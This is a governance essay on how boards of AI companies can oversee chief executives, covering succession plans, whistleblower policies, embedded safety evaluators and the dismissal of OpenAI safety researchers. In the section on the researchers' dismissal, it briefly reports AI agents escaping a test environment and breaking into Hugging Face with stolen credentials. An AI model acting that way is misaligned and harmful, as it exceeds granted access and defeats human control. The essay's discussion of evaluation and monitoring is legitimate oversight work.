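A board with nobody to take over has little leverage, because the chief executive knows it can't risk acting on a bad answer. The executive coach Andrea Petrone (2026), in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days*, argues that Nvidia's board failed a succession test during Huang's absence. When Huang resigned, the directors had a finance chief doing two jobs and, by Petrone's count, one outside candidate. Petrone thinks directors should be able to name someone in the company who could run it immediately and whom the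 senior managers would follow. They should also be able to recall the last time they refused the chief executive something he cared about.

An emergency plan names the person who would take charge immediately and specifies who can sign contracts and speak for the company. At an AI company it should also specify who can approve a model's release, stop a training run and deal with the suppliers of computing power. The board then needs to see the named person at work, for instance running the company while the chief executive takes a long holiday, and to ask whether they would take over after a hostile dismissal. OpenAI's directors evidently had no firm answer from Mira Murati in 2023, and she later signed the letter demanding their resignation.

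When McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019, it had a successor ready. It announced at the same time that Chris Kempczinski, who ran its American business, would replace him, and Easterbrook never came back. But Easterbrook was a hired manager, and few investors thought the company depended on him.

Nvidia's experience is harder to interpret. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, raised the company's forecasts on 17 November and handled the results call well. *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) presents this as proof that Nvidia did not need Huang, yet investors kept selling the shares that week. Petrone also cites a Financial Times report that the board had approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, who extended his contract there on 23 November. Petrone treats Haas as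 an alternative who became unavailable before the directors gave in. But Nvidia announced Huang's return the same day, so Haas may have stayed at Arm because the job was no longer open.

Parent and Hannah (2026), in *When a CEO becomes too big to fire, who holds them accountable?*, reply that the usual advice to have a replacement ready fails once a chief executive is too big to fire. They are right that no plan would have made investors indifferent to losing Huang. But a board only needs someone who can run the company for the months an investigation takes. That is much less demanding than matching the founder, and several people at a large company may be able to do it.

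### Reporting lines to directors

A chief executive controls most of what a board hears. Directors can change this by meeting the heads of safety and compliance regularly without the chief executive, and by requiring the board's consent before anyone dismisses those people or cuts their pay. Nvidia took a step in this direction when it decided that its new compliance officer would report to a board committee.

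Other employees also need a way to raise concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), they can take a safety concern to the compliance team or report it anonymously through a line the team runs. The team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior managers, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy bans retaliation and lets staff go to government authorities without telling OpenAI. It describes this review of safety concerns as a check that the right people are deciding with enough information, not as a formal investigation.

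The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, called OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any leading AI company. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no stated way to go directly to the board committee, no appeal, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. An employee who thought the chief executive had misled the board about a safety review might therefore have to start with people who work for him. California law requires quarterly reports on whistleblowing to a company's officers and directors. OpenAI's policy does not mention these reports, though the company may make them anyway.

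Legal protection for employees who report concerns internally is patchy. AIWI notes that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable, and that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial misconduct, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably complain internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if going outside were just as risky, and the figure alone is not a reason to avoid internal channels.

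Directors who let employees contact them directly may receive many technical disagreements that they lack the time and knowledge to judge. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for handling most safety concerns in ordinary discussions. Someone has to filter the complaints, but that person could report to the directors instead of management.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July. The company's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

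OpenAI fired three safety researchers and described a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but that it gave no specific reasons.

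The researchers replied in a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- Korbak said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
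- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had checked with his managers, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They denied leaking to the press. They also said they had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, which OpenAI never raised with them.

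Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. People with good motives can break confidentiality rules, and a company can use a small breach as a pretext. Either is possible under OpenAI's policy, which treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct but protects reports to public authorities. METR was not a public authority, but it was not an ordinary outsider either. The researchers said the company was still writing its rules during the investigation, and they asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups.

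A board could go further and have independent directors review the dismissal of anyone who works on safety or with evaluators. These researchers wrote to the safety committee only after they had lost their jobs. A company that suspects a leak has to act fast, but it can suspend a person's access immediately and let directors hear both sides before it dismisses anyone. If OpenAI's case was sound, such a review would have made its statement easier to believe.

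### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and then Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's team in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November.

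| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | six staff, with company equipment and workspace | risk assessments, which METR publishes |
| METR | OpenAI | two planned assessments | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people for four months | whether models try to subvert human control |
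| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks on site | how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | specialists in models' internal workings | problems in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The details of these arrangements come from the companies, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

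Critics think OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has a list of pre-approved employees and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

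*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is not a reason to keep the evidence from Anthropic's own directors. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their position, so they could ask for the full version and question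 the evaluators without managers in the room.

The main objection is that evaluators can work only with the company's permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Boards could partly fix the problem of revocable access by giving independent directors the sole power to hire and dismiss the evaluators, as American listed companies already do with their auditors. This would not help if the directors were too close to the chief executive.

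### Evidence before a decision

If directors declare confidence in a chief executive, or dismiss one, before they know the facts, any later change of mind looks like weakness. A sounder process, which OpenAI's directors did not follow in 2023, is for the board to put the chief executive on leave while outside lawyers investigate, and to rely on accounts from people who witnessed the events.

While the lawyers work, the directors can draft what they would tell staff, investors and the public under each possible outcome. The messages to each group should be consistent and include an example or two of the conduct at issue, without identifying a complainant. In its statements about Altman in 2023 and about the three researchers in 2026, OpenAI alleged a loss of trust but gave no examples, which left employees to guess the reasons.

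An investigation takes time, which a founder on leave can use to rally staff and investors. Leaving the chief executive at work during the investigation is riskier. Good evidence could not make up for a lack of votes at WiseTech, but it can keep a board from repeating McDonald's mistake of basing its decision on a false account.

### How McDonald's recovered Easterbrook's severance

In October 2019 the McDonald's board learned that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had broken company policy by having a relationship with an employee. He said it had involved only messages and video calls, and that he had had no other relationships with employees. Investigators searched his phone but not the emails on the company's servers. Within weeks the board dismissed him without cause, which let him keep severance and share awards worth about $40 million by outside estimates.

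After an anonymous tip in July 2020, McDonald's searched its servers. It said it found evidence of sexual relationships between Steve Easterbrook, its former chief executive, and three more employees in the year before his dismissal, and that he had approved a share award worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. McDonald's sued him in Delaware that August. Easterbrook argued that the company already had this information on its servers when it agreed to the severance, but the court let the case proceed.

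McDonald's and Easterbrook settled in December 2021. He returned cash and shares then worth more than $105 million and apologised for failing at times to uphold the company's values. The sum was larger than the original estimate partly because the share price had risen. In January 2023 he accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from running listed companies to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC also found that McDonald's should have told shareholders that it had used discretion in treating the dismissal as without cause.

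McDonald's could recover the money because its severance terms covered misconduct discovered later. A board has to negotiate such a clause before it needs one, since the federal rules on reclaiming pay apply only when a company corrects its accounts. The clause made it safer for McDonald's to part with Easterbrook quickly, but recovery still depended on a chance tip and took more than a year of litigation. Such a clause would also have little effect on a founder as rich as Huang.

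### Sanctions short of dismissal

A board can remove a chief executive as chair if they have used the position to control what directors discuss. The SEC imposed this on Musk at Tesla, but a board can do it without a regulator's order. There is little evidence that it works. Henriques and colleagues mock the idea that an independent chair would have solved Nvidia's problems, since the company already had an independent lead director, Stephen Neal. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first independent chair, refused to take Huang back, then voted with the other directors to reinstate him.

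Narrowing the chief executive's authority can fit the offence better than dismissal. A chief executive who hid a relationship with a supplier would lose control over that supplier's contracts. One who misreported a safety review would lose the power to release models to somebody who reports to the directors. Uber's lawyers proposed something similar for Travis Kalanick in 2017, but he resigned before the company could try it. These limits are easiest to enforce on acts that leave a record, such as signing a contract. Directors will find it much harder to tell whether a chief executive still pressures staff in private.

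A partial sanction makes sense when a chief executive has a conflict of interest or has shown careless judgement. If the chief executive has deliberately lied to the directors, it may only postpone the dismissal, because the board still relies on that person for information about other subjects.

### When the dispute is about safety

Personal misconduct has usually already happened, so investigators can establish the facts and compare them with a written rule. A safety dispute may instead concern a forecast, such as whether a model that has harmed nobody could escape control next year. Lawyers can find out what the chief executive knew and told the board, but they cannot determine whether the forecast is right.

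| Measure | Personal misconduct | Disputed safety forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tested successor | makes leave or dismissal practical | less help if the successor shares the chief executive's view |
| Direct line to directors | protects complainants from the accused | lets directors hear dissent from specialists |
| Embedded evaluators | little use | an informed second opinion |
| Investigation by lawyers | establishes the facts | shows only who knew and reported what |
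| Narrower authority | suits conflicts of interest | lets directors delay a release without dismissing anyone |
| Pay recovery | suits concealment | unsuitable for an honest mistake |

Even evaluators with unusual access may disagree about what they see. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A board that dismissed a chief executive over such evidence would punish them for a judgement that might prove correct. Reclaiming pay would be worse, because executives would learn not to put their doubts in writing.

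Delaying a release is easier to reverse than a dismissal and gives the company time to gather evidence. Competitors may move ahead in the meantime, and managers will raise that objection every time. Directors can reduce these disputes by agreeing with the chief executive, before testing begins, on which results would stop a release. If the chief executive then hides or misstates a result, the board can investigate that as a question of fact, as it would any other misconduct.
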